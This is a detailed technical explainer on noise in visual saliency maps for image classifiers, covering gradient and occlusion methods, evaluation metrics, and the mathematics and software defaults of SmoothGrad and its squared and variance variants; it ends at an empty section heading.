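# Reducing noise in visual saliency maps with SmoothGrad and RISE

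## What is a saliency map, and why does it look noisy?

A saliency map gives each pixel in an image a score for its importance to a model's output for one class. People usually view the map as a heatmap next to the photograph and use it to check whether an image classifier responds to, say, a cow or the grass under it. Many of these maps look speckled, and many change even when nothing important has changed. SmoothGrad and RISE reduce this noise by averaging. SmoothGrad averages gradients over copies of the image with random noise added, and RISE averages random masks, weighting each one by the model's score on the image with that mask applied.

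An image classifier takes the pixel values $x$ of an image and computes a class score $S_c(x)$ for every class $c$ it can recognise. It predicts the class with the highest score. Many of the networks in this literature were trained on ImageNet-1K, which has 1,281,167 training photographs in 1,000 classes (Mucsányi, Kirchhof et al., *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, 2023).

The class score is usually the logit, which is the network's output before a last step (softmax) turns all the outputs into probabilities $p_c$ that add up to 1. The choice matters for anyone who wants to take derivatives. Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, apply the chain rule and get

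$$\nabla p_c = p_c\Big(\nabla S_c - \sum_j p_j \nabla S_j\Big),$$

which goes to zero as $p_c$ approaches 0 or 1. For a very confident classifier, then, the derivatives of the probability almost vanish, and Woerl and colleagues differentiate the logit instead.

### Differentiating the score, or hiding parts of the image

The fastest way to find out which pixels matter is to differentiate the class score with respect to every pixel and arrange the derivatives in the shape of the image:

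$$M_c(x) = \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x}.$$

Each entry in the raw gradient map, or vanilla gradient, is the rate at which the score changes when that pixel changes by a tiny amount. A single backward pass through the network computes every entry. A colour pixel has three derivatives (red, green and blue), each with a sign. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues found in *SmoothGrad* (2017) that taking absolute values gave clearer pictures on ImageNet. They think this is probably because the sign depends on context, since a dark ball on a bright background would have negative derivatives and a white ball on a dark background would have positive ones.

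The other way is to hide part of the image and see how the score changes. This is called occlusion, and *Saliency Strikes Back* (Muzellec, Fel and colleagues, 2023) traces it to Zeiler and Fergus. The user covers one region with a fill value such as grey, runs the network again, assigns the result to the covered pixels, and moves on to the next region. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) ran a version with a 64 × 64 square that moves 8 pixels at a time. If the square stays inside a 224 × 224 image, it has 21 positions in each direction, so the network runs 441 times. Occlusion is therefore much slower than computing a gradient, but it needs only the model's outputs, not its weights.

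A derivative describes how the score responds to an infinitesimal change in one pixel, while occlusion describes how it responds to the removal of thousands of pixels together. Occluding one region at a time can also miss regions that matter in combination. If either eye of a face is enough for a high score, covering one eye at a time barely lowers the score, so both eyes look unimportant. RISE and some related methods therefore hide several regions at once.

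### Scoring a map without an answer key

Nobody has a correct saliency map to compare others with. A box that a person has drawn around the object is an imperfect substitute, because it shows where the object is, and the classifier may depend on something else. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a car on a road. If the road contributes to the "car" score, a good map should highlight the road, but comparing the map with the box would penalize it for doing so. "Importance" also has no single definition, so a gradient map and an occlusion map of the same image can disagree without either being wrong.

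Petsiuk and colleagues therefore test a map against the model itself. For the deletion score, they set the most salient pixels to zero, record the probability of the class, set the next most salient pixels to zero, and continue until nothing remains. The score is the area under the curve of probability against the share of pixels removed. If the map has found the pixels that the output depends on, the probability collapses early and the area is small. Here is an invented example with two maps of one image:

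| Share of pixels removed | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, order from map A | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Probability, order from map B | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

The area is the sum of the averages of each pair of neighbouring values, multiplied by the step of 0.25. Map A's area is 0.25 × (0.65 + 0.30 + 0.15 + 0.10) = 0.30. Map B's is 0.60, so A is better.

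The insertion score instead starts from a blurred copy of the image and restores the most salient pixels first, so a large area is good. Petsiuk and colleagues chose blur over a plain canvas because restored pixels on a plain canvas form sharp-edged shapes, and a classifier may classify an oval one as a balloon. In their tests, sliding-window occlusion scored 0.142 on deletion and 0.662 on insertion with ResNet50, a common 50-layer network. Muzellec and colleagues subtract the deletion score from the insertion score, which would give 0.520 here. All of these scores depend on what replaces the missing pixels.

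Deletion and insertion concern faithfulness, meaning how well a map reflects what the model's output depends on. Stability needs a comparison between two maps, and three measures are common. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares maps $a$ and $b$ in small windows:

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(a,b)=\frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b+C_1)(2\sigma_{ab}+C_2)}{(\mu_a^2+\mu_b^2+C_1)(\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2+C_2)}.$$

Here $\mu$ is a window's mean, $\sigma^2$ is its variance, and $\sigma_{ab}$ is the covariance of the two windows. The small constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ prevent division by zero. The average over all windows is 1 for identical maps.

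Spearman's rank correlation ranks the pixels of each map by saliency and correlates the ranks, ignoring the pixels' positions. A value of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The result can depend on whether the saliency values keep their signs. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) describes maps that still looked like the original after the experimenters randomised a network's top layers, although the rank correlation without absolute values had fallen to zero. Zeros in the same positions in both maps can also inflate the correlation. In *A Note about: Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), two random vectors with zeros in the same half of their positions have a rank correlation above 0.8.

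Top-k overlap is the simplest of the three. It is the share of the $k$ most salient pixels that two maps have in common. With $k$ = 1,000 on a 224 × 224 image, two unrelated maps would share about 2% of these pixels by chance.

### Five different things that people call noise

| Kind | What changes | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Speckle | Nothing: neighbouring pixels of one map differ sharply | Everything |
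| Sampling error | The random seed | Image, model, settings |
| Dependence on settings | Noise level, mask size, fill value and so on | Image, model |
| Dependence on the image | Pixel values, by an amount too small to see | Model, method |
| Dependence on training | The network's weights, after a new training run | Image, architecture, training data, method |

A map can have one of these problems without the others. The raw gradient map is the standard example of speckle, but it has no sampling error because it involves no random draw and comes out the same on every run. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) measures speckle with total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels.

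Heatmaps from methods that sample or search depend on the random seed and the settings. *SAM* (2020) tests both for Meaningful Perturbation, which optimises an initial mask. The study uses SSIM to compare heatmaps from different seeds, and also varies the blur radius and the number of optimisation steps. Heatmaps agreed better across seeds when the classifier was robust, so noise from the seed also depends partly on the model.

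Small changes to an image can greatly change its saliency map. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) took 512 ImageNet images that a network classified correctly and randomly moved every pixel value up or down by 8. The predicted labels stayed the same, but the 1,000 most salient pixels before and after overlapped by less than 30% on average, both for raw gradients and for two more elaborate gradient-based methods. That overlap is well above chance but low for images that look alike. Ghorbani and colleagues argue that the gradient is correct for both images and differs because the network's sensitivity differs.

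Retraining is the last kind. Woerl and colleagues trained 30 copies of ResNet18, an 18-layer relative of ResNet50, on a ten-class subset of ImageNet, each from a new random start. The copies were about equally accurate (87.4% to 89.1%). For each image, the researchers divided the size of the average map by the size of the spread around it, and the ratio for raw gradients was 0.59. Across two datasets and three architectures, it ranged from 0.44 to 0.59, so the part that varied between copies was roughly twice as large as the part they shared. Pure noise would give about 0.18 with 30 copies, so the maps do share some signal. *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* (2024) points out that sensitivity to the particular network is useful for debugging that network, but harmful to someone who wants to use the map to learn about the disease or object in the picture.

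### Where speckle comes from

In *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (2019), Kim, Seo and colleagues listed three existing explanations for the speckle and said that nobody had rigorously verified any of them. They added a fourth, and later work has added at least one more.

The speckle may be accurate. Smilkov and colleagues concede that pixels scattered across the image might be central to the network's decision. Kim and colleagues tested this by pasting a 10 × 10 patch of random noise into the upper left corner of every training image in CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. Training on these images barely changed the network's test accuracy, but its raw gradient maps were nonzero on the patch. The experiment shows that a network can be sensitive to pixels that carry no information about the class. Kim and colleagues conclude that the maps can be "untruthful", which goes a little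 too far, because a nonzero derivative means that the score does change when the patch's pixel values change, so the map is right about the network.

Most of these networks use ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. Kim and colleagues propose that irrelevant features often reach these units with positive values and pass through, leaving nonzero gradients in the background. When they blanked out activations inside the network, losing background activations hurt the correct class much less than losing object activations, although the network kept both about equally often. They also warn that some speckle may not come from irrelevant features.

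Saturation is a different problem, which can leave important pixels out of a map. Suppose the score rises with a pixel's brightness up to 0.5 and is flat beyond that. At brightness 0.8 the derivative is zero, even though blacking the pixel out would lower the score. If saturation adds to the speckle at all, it does so indirectly, because scaling the map for display makes everything else look brighter when the derivatives on the object are small.

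Muzellec and colleagues looked for the cause of the noise in the network's architecture. Max-pooling layers shrink an image by keeping only the largest value in each small block. On the backward pass, the whole gradient goes to that one position, whereas average-pooling spreads it evenly across the block. In ResNet50, the fine-grained part of the gradient rose sharply at each max-pooling step, and when they swapped in average-pooling, the two networks clearly diverged. An untrained ResNet50 showed a similar trend, which is evidence against the idea that speckle mostly reflects what a network has learned. When they removed the fine-grained part, the rest of the gradient predicted how the score responds to small changes in the image almost as well as the full gradient did, and much better than a shuffled one.

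Smilkov and colleagues based SmoothGrad on a conjecture about why saliency maps look noisy. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its gradient is constant within each linear region and jumps at the boundaries. They suggest that these jumps are so close together that the derivative at any one point is partly accidental. To illustrate this, they drew one sample $\epsilon$ of Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.01, moved in a straight line from an image $x$ to $x+\epsilon$, and plotted one pixel's red, green and blue derivatives along the way as fractions of the largest derivative in the image. The three derivatives fluctuated widely, even though the two end images look the same to a person and the network classified every image on the line correctly. The illustration covers only one pixel in one image along one direction, but *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still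 gives the conjecture as the reason for smoothing.

Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, computed the gradients of toy networks with one input and one output at 256 evenly spaced inputs. With one hidden layer, the gradient resembled a random walk, so nearby inputs had similar gradients. With 24 layers, it looked like white noise. They proved that in a plain network the correlation between the gradients at two typical inputs is $1/2^L$, where $L$ is the number of layers, or about 0.001 for ten layers. A neuron that is active for one input has about a one in two chance of being active for the other. A path through the network contributes to both gradients only if every neuron on it is active for both inputs, so the share of one input's active paths that are also active for the other halves with each layer.

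In residual networks such as ResNet50, shortcuts carry a layer's input past it, and the correlation falls only as $1/\sqrt{L}$, given the usual normalisation. Experiments with convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 agreed with the theory. But the analysis applies to networks before training, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect the effect to weaken during training. It also concerns gradients at different inputs, while speckle is a difference between neighbouring pixels at one input. Muzellec and colleagues found plenty of speckle in ResNet50, where shattering should be mild, so shattering is probably not the main cause there.

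These explanations can all be true at once, but they call for different remedies. If pooling causes the noise, one can filter the fine detail out of a single gradient map, as Muzellec and colleagues do. If the derivative fluctuates with changes to the image too small to see, its value at the exact image is a poor estimate of its values nearby, so Smilkov and colleagues concluded that a local average would be more meaningful.

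## How does SmoothGrad produce its map?

Nobody can compute that local average exactly. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 pixel values, and the average would have to cover every nearby combination of them. Smilkov and colleagues estimate it from a random sample instead. For an image $x$ and a class $c$, SmoothGrad works as follows:

1. Draw a random number for every pixel value from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$, and add these numbers to the image.
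2. Run the network on this noisy copy and differentiate the score of class $c$ with respect to the copy's pixel values.
3. Repeat both steps with fresh noise until there are $n$ gradient maps.
4. Average the $n$ maps at each position and turn the result into a picture.

As a formula, with $M_c$ for the raw gradient map, the average is

$$\hat M_c(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} M_c(x+\epsilon_i),\qquad \epsilon_i\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2).$$

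The average runs across copies and never mixes neighbouring pixels, so it differs from simply blurring the raw gradient map. Here is an invented example with two pixels and four noisy copies:

| Derivative of the class score | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Copy 3 | Copy 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel A, on the object | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Pixel B, in the background | 3 | −2 | −3 | 2 | 0 |

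Pixel B has a large derivative in every copy, but its sign changes from copy to copy and the average is zero. A raw gradient map comes from a single image, so it could easily show B as brighter than A.

The class has to stay the same for all the noisy copies. It can change in MONAI, a software toolkit for medical images, if the user doesn't name a class. The code then picks the highest-scoring class separately for each copy, so any copy that the network misclassifies adds the gradient of another class to the average.

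SmoothGrad requires $n$ forward and $n$ backward passes, while the raw gradient map requires one of each. With 50 copies, it takes about 50 times as much computation as the raw gradient map, but still less than the 441 forward passes of sliding-window occlusion. The copies don't depend on each other, so a graphics card can process many of them at once.

### Settings chosen by eye

The user has to choose $\sigma$ and $n$. Smilkov and colleagues state the noise level as a share of the pixel range, $\sigma/(x_{max}-x_{min})$, and recommend 10% to 20%. For pixel values from 0 to 255, that is a standard deviation of about 25 to 51, which is easily visible. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, it is 10 to 20 times the noise they use to illustrate how the derivatives fluctuate.

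The researchers chose the noise range of 10% to 20% by looking at maps. Using Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, they tested several noise levels on ImageNet photographs, including five of gazelles, and averaged the maps from 50 noisy copies of each photograph at each level. They judged that 10% to 20% gave sharp maps that still kept the structure of the photograph, but added that the ideal level depends on the image.

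They chose the number of copies in the same way. At 10% noise, the maps became smoother as $n$ grew, with little visible change beyond 50. The ranking of individual pixels may need more copies to settle, even if the heatmap looks the same. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, averaged only 15 copies and credited that number, rather than 50, to the SmoothGrad paper.

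### The inspection of 200 images

Smilkov and colleagues compared SmoothGrad with the raw gradient and two other methods. Integrated Gradients deals with saturation by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a baseline image $\bar x$, often plain black, to the actual image, and multiplying the result by the difference between the two:

$$E_{IG}(x)=(x-\bar x)\int_0^1\frac{\partial S_c(\bar x+\alpha(x-\bar x))}{\partial x}\,d\alpha.$$

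Guided Backpropagation changes the backward pass instead. At every ReLU it discards negative gradients, so that only positive contributions travel back to the image.

Smilkov et al. inspected a random sample of 200 images for visual coherence, meaning that the map highlights the object and not the background. SmoothGrad's maps were consistently more coherent than those of the raw gradient and Integrated Gradients. SmoothGrad helped most when the object stood against a uniform background, where Guided Backpropagation tended to fail. In the three examples they give of SmoothGrad making little difference, Guided Backpropagation produced the sharpest maps. They couldn't explain this pattern, and concede that SmoothGrad may sharpen maps for reasons other than the one they proposed, for instance because noise affects some textures more than others.

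A second comparison used images with two recognisable objects, such as a cat and a dog. It computed a map for each class, scaled both to run from 0 to 1, and subtracted one from the other. If a method distinguishes the classes, the difference is strongly positive on one object and strongly negative on the other. Judged by eye, SmoothGrad separated the classes best, and Guided Backpropagation seemed to do worst.

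The random sample guards against showing only the successes, but the judges had invented the method and reported no scores. Their idea of coherence also has the same weakness as a hand-drawn box, since the classifier may really use the background. A sharp map may also be unfaithful to the network. Guided Backpropagation's maps can be very sharp, yet *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* reports that they hardly changed when the experimenters replaced the network's trained weights with random ones. The 200 images are therefore good evidence that SmoothGrad makes maps look cleaner, but very little evidence about whether those maps are faithful.

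### Absolute values, squares and variances

The formula averages signed derivatives, but Smilkov and colleagues display their ImageNet maps as absolute values and don't specify which operation comes first. If a pixel's derivative is +1 in one copy and −1 in the other, averaging first gives 0, while taking absolute values first gives 1. Averaging first therefore makes a pixel bright only if its derivative has the same sign in most copies, whereas taking absolute values first makes it bright if the score responds strongly to it in either direction.

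Squaring also removes the sign. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the derivative in each copy before averaging, and VarGrad takes the variance across the copies. If $g_i$ is a pixel's derivative in copy $i$ and $\bar g$ is the average, which is the SmoothGrad value, then

$$\text{SmoothGrad-Squared}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n g_i^2,\qquad \text{VarGrad}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n (g_i-\bar g)^2.$$

Multiplying out the square in VarGrad gives

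$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n (g_i-\bar g)^2=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n g_i^2-2\bar g\cdot\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n g_i+\bar g^2=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n g_i^2-\bar g^2,$$

because the sum in the middle term is $\bar g$ again. Rearranged, this is

$$\text{SmoothGrad-Squared}=(\text{SmoothGrad})^2+\text{VarGrad}.$$

The identity is exact when the variance is computed by dividing by $n$, as it is here. Captum, an interpretability library for PyTorch, uses it to compute VarGrad by subtracting the squared mean from the mean of the squares.

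SmoothGrad-Squared is therefore large for two kinds of pixel: those with a strong and steady derivative, and those whose derivative swings widely around zero. The two pixels from the earlier example show how much this can matter:

| | SmoothGrad | Average of absolute values | SmoothGrad-Squared | VarGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel A | 2 | 2 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Pixel B | 0 | 2.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 |

SmoothGrad ranks the object pixel first, and the other three rank the background pixel first. I made up these numbers to show the contrast, and real pixels may rarely differ this much.

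If the score is a weighted sum of the pixel values, its derivatives are the weights and stay the same whatever noise is added. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* points out that SmoothGrad then returns the weights, but VarGrad returns zero everywhere, even for the pixels with the largest weights. VarGrad can still be useful for deep networks. Hooker and colleagues found that VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared did far better than plain SmoothGrad in tests that removed the top-ranked pixels and retrained the network.

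### Which version does the software compute?

Hooker and colleagues describe SmoothGrad-Squared as an unpublished variant, but it is the default in SmoothGrad's own open-source code, which is now part of the *Saliency Library* from Google's PAIR research team. MONAI also squares each gradient by default, then adds up the squares, takes the square root and divides by $n$. The resulting map ranks the pixels in exactly the same order as SmoothGrad-Squared.

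In Captum, smoothing is a wrapper around another method. Captum's raw gradient method returns absolute values unless the user turns this off, so smoothing it averages absolute values by default. tf-keras-vis, a visualisation library for Keras models, also takes absolute values before averaging. The documentation for InterpretDL, an interpretability library, describes its result as the average of the gradients, which matches the published formula.

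| Library | What it averages by default | Copies | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | Squared gradients | 25 | 15% of the range |
| MONAI | Squared gradients, followed by a square root | 25 | 15% of the range |
| Captum | Absolute gradients | 5 | $\sigma$ = 1.0 |
| tf-keras-vis | Absolute gradients | 0 (raw gradient) | 20% of the range |
| InterpretDL | Gradients | 50 | 0.1 |

So four of these five libraries discard the sign before averaging. Xplique avoids the confusion by calling the squared version *SquareGrad*.

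Captum's noise setting is easy to get wrong because it uses the same units as the input. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a standard deviation of 1.0 is 100% of the range, at least five times what Smilkov and colleagues recommend. If preprocessing stretches the values over 5 units, the same setting is 20% of the range. Captum, MONAI and tf-keras-vis add the noise without clipping the result, so the network receives some pixel values that no photograph could contain.

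Another difference is that InterpretDL differentiates the probability by default. Those derivatives are nearly zero when the classifier is very confident, so the average mostly reflects the copies on which it is less confident.

If a paper gives only the name SmoothGrad, it could therefore be referring to any of several calculations. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) proposes a ten-item checklist for reporting the assumptions behind this kind of map. A useful SmoothGrad report would include at least the noise level, the number of noisy copies, the output that was differentiated, and whether the sign was removed before or after averaging.

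### Turning the average into a picture

The average has three values per pixel, one for each colour channel, but a heatmap needs only one. *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari, 2021) describes taking the largest absolute value of the three. PAIR's greyscale display adds the absolute values instead. The choice can change which pixel ranks higher. A pixel with channel values 3, 0 and 0 scores 3 under both rules, while a pixel with 2, 2 and 2 scores 2 under the first and 6 under the second.

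Signed maps need a diverging colour scale, with one colour for positive values and another for negative ones. Smilkov and colleagues think the sign is worth keeping for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, because these are always white and a positive derivative is evidence for the class. The PAIR library also has a diverging display, but it is of little use with the default settings, which square the values and so leave no negative ones.

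A few pixels usually have much larger gradients than the rest, so a map scaled to the largest value can come out almost entirely black. Smilkov and colleagues cap the values at the 99th percentile, which gives about 500 pixels full brightness on a 224 × 224 map. If the largest value was 50 times the 99th percentile, a pixel at that percentile goes from 2% brightness to 100%. The cap can make an object visible in an otherwise nearly black map without changing the model or the gradients.

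Some methods also multiply the map by the image. This makes sense if importance means contribution to the score, because in a weighted sum, pixel $i$ contributes its weight times its value, $w_i x_i$. The product usually looks simpler and sharper, but some of the sharpness may come from the image itself. An edge between black and white in the image produces an edge in the product even if the gradient has none there. And if black is 0, a black ball on a white background is always 0 in the product, however much the classifier depends on it. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* replaced the gradient with random numbers, and the structure of the image still dominated the product. Smilkov and colleagues show their comparisons both with and without the multiplication.

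### Smoothing other methods, and training with noise

Step 2 can use any method that turns an image into a map, not just the raw gradient. Smilkov and colleagues tried Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation, and both gave maps that looked more coherent. However, if the method itself needs several gradients, it must compute them for every noisy copy. Hooker and colleagues used 25 steps for Integrated Gradients and 15 noisy copies, so each smoothed map took 375 gradients.

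Smilkov and colleagues also added noise to the images during training, an old technique for preventing overfitting. For both the MNIST network and Inception, they compared adding noise during training, when making the map, at both stages, and at neither. Training with noise cleaned up the maps even without SmoothGrad. The two effects seemed to add up, and using both gave the most coherent maps.

Training with noise changes the weights, so the cleaner map describes a different network. That suits someone who is building a classifier and wants readable maps. Of the two methods, only averaging over noisy copies of the image works for explaining a network that is already in use.

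## What does an average of gradients over noisy images measure?

With enough noisy copies, SmoothGrad returns an exact gradient, but it is the gradient of a blurred version of the class score. The blurred score of an image is the network's average score over every noisy copy that the Gaussian could produce:

$$\tilde S_c(x)=\mathbb E_\epsilon\big[S_c(x+\epsilon)\big],\qquad \epsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I),$$

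where $\mathbb E_\epsilon$ stands for the average over the noise. Now brighten pixel $i$ of the original image by a tiny amount. The same pixel brightens by the same amount in every noisy copy, so the change in the average score is the average of the changes in the individual scores:

$$\frac{\partial \tilde S_c(x)}{\partial x_i}=\mathbb E_\epsilon\left[\frac{\partial S_c(x+\epsilon)}{\partial x_i}\right].$$

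The right-hand side is the value that SmoothGrad's average approaches as $n$ grows. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues, 2020) describes a SmoothGrad map as the raw gradient map of a different model, one that adds random noise to a photograph many times, runs the original network on each copy and averages the scores. *AdaptGrad* (2024) uses the same identity to distinguish the effects of SmoothGrad's two settings. The noise level $\sigma$ determines which map the average approaches, and $n$ only determines how close it gets, so extra copies can't make up for a poorly chosen $\sigma$.

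For the identity to hold, Sarpong and Commey require the gradient to grow no faster than a polynomial. The score must also have no jumps. If a score jumps from 0 to 1 at some brightness, its gradient is zero on both sides of the jump, so the average gradient is zero even though the blurred score rises steadily. ReLU networks meet both conditions. Their gradient is undefined at kinks, but a noisy copy has zero probability of landing exactly on one.

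The average must also keep the gradients' signs to be the gradient of a smoothed model. Sarpong and Commey point out that the absolute-value version of SmoothGrad, the default in Captum and tf-keras-vis, is not such a gradient.

### Blurring over images, not over pixels

SmoothGrad's blur mixes the score of one image with the scores of similar images. It works in 150,528 dimensions, one for each pixel value in the image, whereas the Gaussian blur in photo-editing software mixes each pixel with its neighbours in two dimensions, row and column.

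SmoothGrad is different from blurring the gradient map in a photo editor. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of the pixel values, with weights that alternate between +1 and −1 like the squares of a chessboard. The raw gradient map has the same chessboard pattern, so it looks very speckled. All nearby images have the same gradient, so SmoothGrad returns the same map at every noise level. Blurring the map would turn it an even grey.

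The identity alone therefore doesn't explain why SmoothGrad's maps usually have less speckle. One possible explanation depends on the training data. Neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to be similar, and Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* that, for a network trained on such data, sharp changes in the score as pixel values change go together with fine detail across the gradient map. Their proof covers one training image and one explained image, and uses a linear approximation of the score around a sharp change.

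They also tested the link by training networks that differed only in how rounded the corner of the ReLU was. They used Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes), CIFAR-10 and two sizes of Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet, with ten random seeds for each. On average, the rounder the corner, the less fine detail the gradient maps had. This supports the idea that a smoother score gives a less speckled map, although rounding the ReLU before training changes what the network learns, whereas SmoothGrad blurs the score of a network that is already trained.

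### A small wave on a slope

An invented score with a single pixel shows what the blur removes:

$$f(x)=x+0.01\sin(200x).$$

The score rises with brightness and never strays more than 0.01 from the straight line $x$. On a graph with $x$ running from 0 to 1, the wave would be barely visible. Its derivative is another matter:

$$f'(x)=1+2\cos(200x),$$

which swings between −1 and 3. Depending on the exact brightness, the raw gradient can be three times too large or have the wrong sign for the overall trend.

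To find the SmoothGrad value, average $\cos(200(x+\epsilon))$ over the noise. This cosine equals $\cos(200x)\cos(200\epsilon)-\sin(200x)\sin(200\epsilon)$. The second part averages to zero, because positive and negative noise cancel. In the first part, the average of $\cos(200\epsilon)$ for Gaussian noise is $e^{-(200\sigma)^2/2}$. The smoothed gradient is therefore

$$\mathbb E_\epsilon[f'(x+\epsilon)]=1+2e^{-(200\sigma)^2/2}\cos(200x).$$

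At $\sigma$ = 0.01 the averaged gradient varies by only 0.27 around 1, and at $\sigma$ = 0.02 by less than 0.001. Smilkov and colleagues had this case in mind when they proposed SmoothGrad, and here the average does recover the trend.

The same arithmetic removes variation that matters. Replace the wave with a slower and taller one, $0.1\sin(20x)$, so that the raw gradient again runs from −1 to 3:

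| Noise $\sigma$ | Smoothed gradient with the fast wave | Smoothed gradient with the slow wave |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 to 3 | −1 to 3 |
| 0.01 | 0.73 to 1.27 | −0.96 to 2.96 |
| 0.02 | 0.999 to 1.001 | −0.85 to 2.85 |
| 0.1 | 1.000 | 0.73 to 1.27 |
| 0.2 | 1.000 | 0.999 to 1.001 |

With the slow wave, the score falls by about 0.07 over some stretches where brightness rises by about 0.10, or a tenth of the range from black to white. A person could see that change, and the network does respond to it. Yet the smoothed gradient is positive everywhere at $\sigma$ = 0.1 and practically 1 everywhere at 0.2. These are the two ends of the range that Smilkov and colleagues recommend, for pixel values from 0 to 1. SmoothGrad removes variation according to its scale, regardless of whether the variation is an accident of training or something the classifier relies on.

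### Does SmoothGrad smooth the gradient at all?

Seo, Choe and colleagues (2018), in *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion, that SmoothGrad "does not make the gradient of the score function smooth". They wrote the gradient at each noisy copy as a Taylor series around the original image and averaged the series term by term. Odd powers of the noise average to zero, while even powers leave a power of $\sigma$. For one pixel with raw gradient $M(x)$, their result simplifies to

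$$\hat M(x)\approx M(x)+\frac{\sigma^2}{2}M''(x)+\frac{\sigma^4}{8}M''''(x)+\dots=\sum_{p=0}^{\infty}\frac{1}{p!}\left(\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\right)^{p}M^{(2p)}(x),$$

where $M^{(2p)}$ is $M$ differentiated $2p$ times. The raw gradient appears in full as the first term, and the others contain only its higher derivatives. Seo and colleagues looked for a term that smooths the raw gradient, didn't find one, and concluded that SmoothGrad adds higher-order derivatives to the gradient instead of smoothing it.

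The wave can test this. For $M(x)=1+2\cos(200x)$, differentiating twice multiplies the cosine by $-200^2$, so the series becomes

$$1+2\cos(200x)\sum_{p=0}^{\infty}\frac{1}{p!}\left(-\frac{(200\sigma)^2}{2}\right)^{p}=1+2e^{-(200\sigma)^2/2}\cos(200x).$$

This is exactly the smoothed gradient from before, so the two accounts agree. Seo and colleagues missed the smoothing because it appears only when the terms are added together. At $\sigma$ = 0.01, the factor in front of the wave is the sum 1 − 2 + 2 − 1.33 + 0.67 − …, which converges to 0.135. Stopping after two terms gives −1, which flips the wave upside down without changing its height. Seo and colleagues concede that nobody can practically compute the series for a real network, so they couldn't have seen the terms cancel in an experiment.

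*Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* proves that if the slope of a score never exceeds $L$, moving the image by a distance $d$ changes the gradient of the blurred score by at most $Ld/\sigma$. Doubling the noise level $\sigma$ halves this limit.

Seo and colleagues' second conclusion is that VarGrad is independent of the gradient. It is right in a narrow sense, since adding a constant to every gradient leaves the variance unchanged. For small noise, a pixel's VarGrad value is approximately

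$$\sigma^2\sum_j\left(\frac{\partial^2 S_c}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}\right)^2,$$

so it measures how quickly the pixel's derivative changes as the image changes. However, the series they print for VarGrad leaves out some of the covariances, such as the one between $\epsilon$ and $\epsilon^3$, and fails for larger noise. Take the fast wave at $\sigma$ = 0.01, at a brightness where $\cos(200x)=0$. The first term of their series is 16 and none of the others is negative. The true variance is about 2, and a quantity that stays between −1 and 3 can never have a variance above 4.

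### The series fails at the kinks of a ReLU network

A Taylor series uses only the derivatives at one point. The score of a ReLU network is linear around almost every image, so its second and higher derivatives there are zero. Seo and colleagues' series would then give the raw gradient map at every noise level, which is wrong once some noisy copies fall in a different linear region.

The simplest example is the function $|x|$, which two ReLU units can compute. At $x = 0.1$ its slope is 1 and every higher derivative is zero, so the series gives a SmoothGrad value of 1. But with $\sigma = 0.1$, about 16% of the noisy copies fall below zero, where the slope is −1, so the true value is 0.84 − 0.16 = 0.68. For VarGrad, the series gives 0, but the true variance is 0.53.

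Seo and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that most networks are only piecewise differentiable, and cite theorems showing that networks can closely approximate smooth functions. But two functions can have nearly the same values and very different slopes. For example, the score with the fast wave is within 0.01 of a straight line everywhere, but its derivative differs from the line's slope by as much as 2.

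The blur identity doesn't have this problem, because it needs only first derivatives at the noisy copies. A ReLU network's second derivatives are zero wherever they exist, but the blurred network is infinitely differentiable. *SmoothHess* (2023) studies how pixels interact by using the identity to estimate the blurred network's second derivatives from the original network's gradients at noisy copies.

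The kink in $|x|$ can also be used to check published limits on how quickly a SmoothGrad map can change. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues, 2021) states that the map changes by at most $Ld/(2\sigma)$ over a distance $d$, half the limit in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*. For $|x|$, where $L = 1$, the smoothed gradient climbs from −1 to 1 and is steepest at the kink, where it changes at a rate of $\sqrt{2/\pi}/\sigma$, or about $0.80/\sigma$. That rate is above the smaller limit of $0.5/\sigma$ but within the larger limit of $1/\sigma$. Both papers are correct that the limit is inversely proportional to $\sigma$.

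### The noise level selects a band

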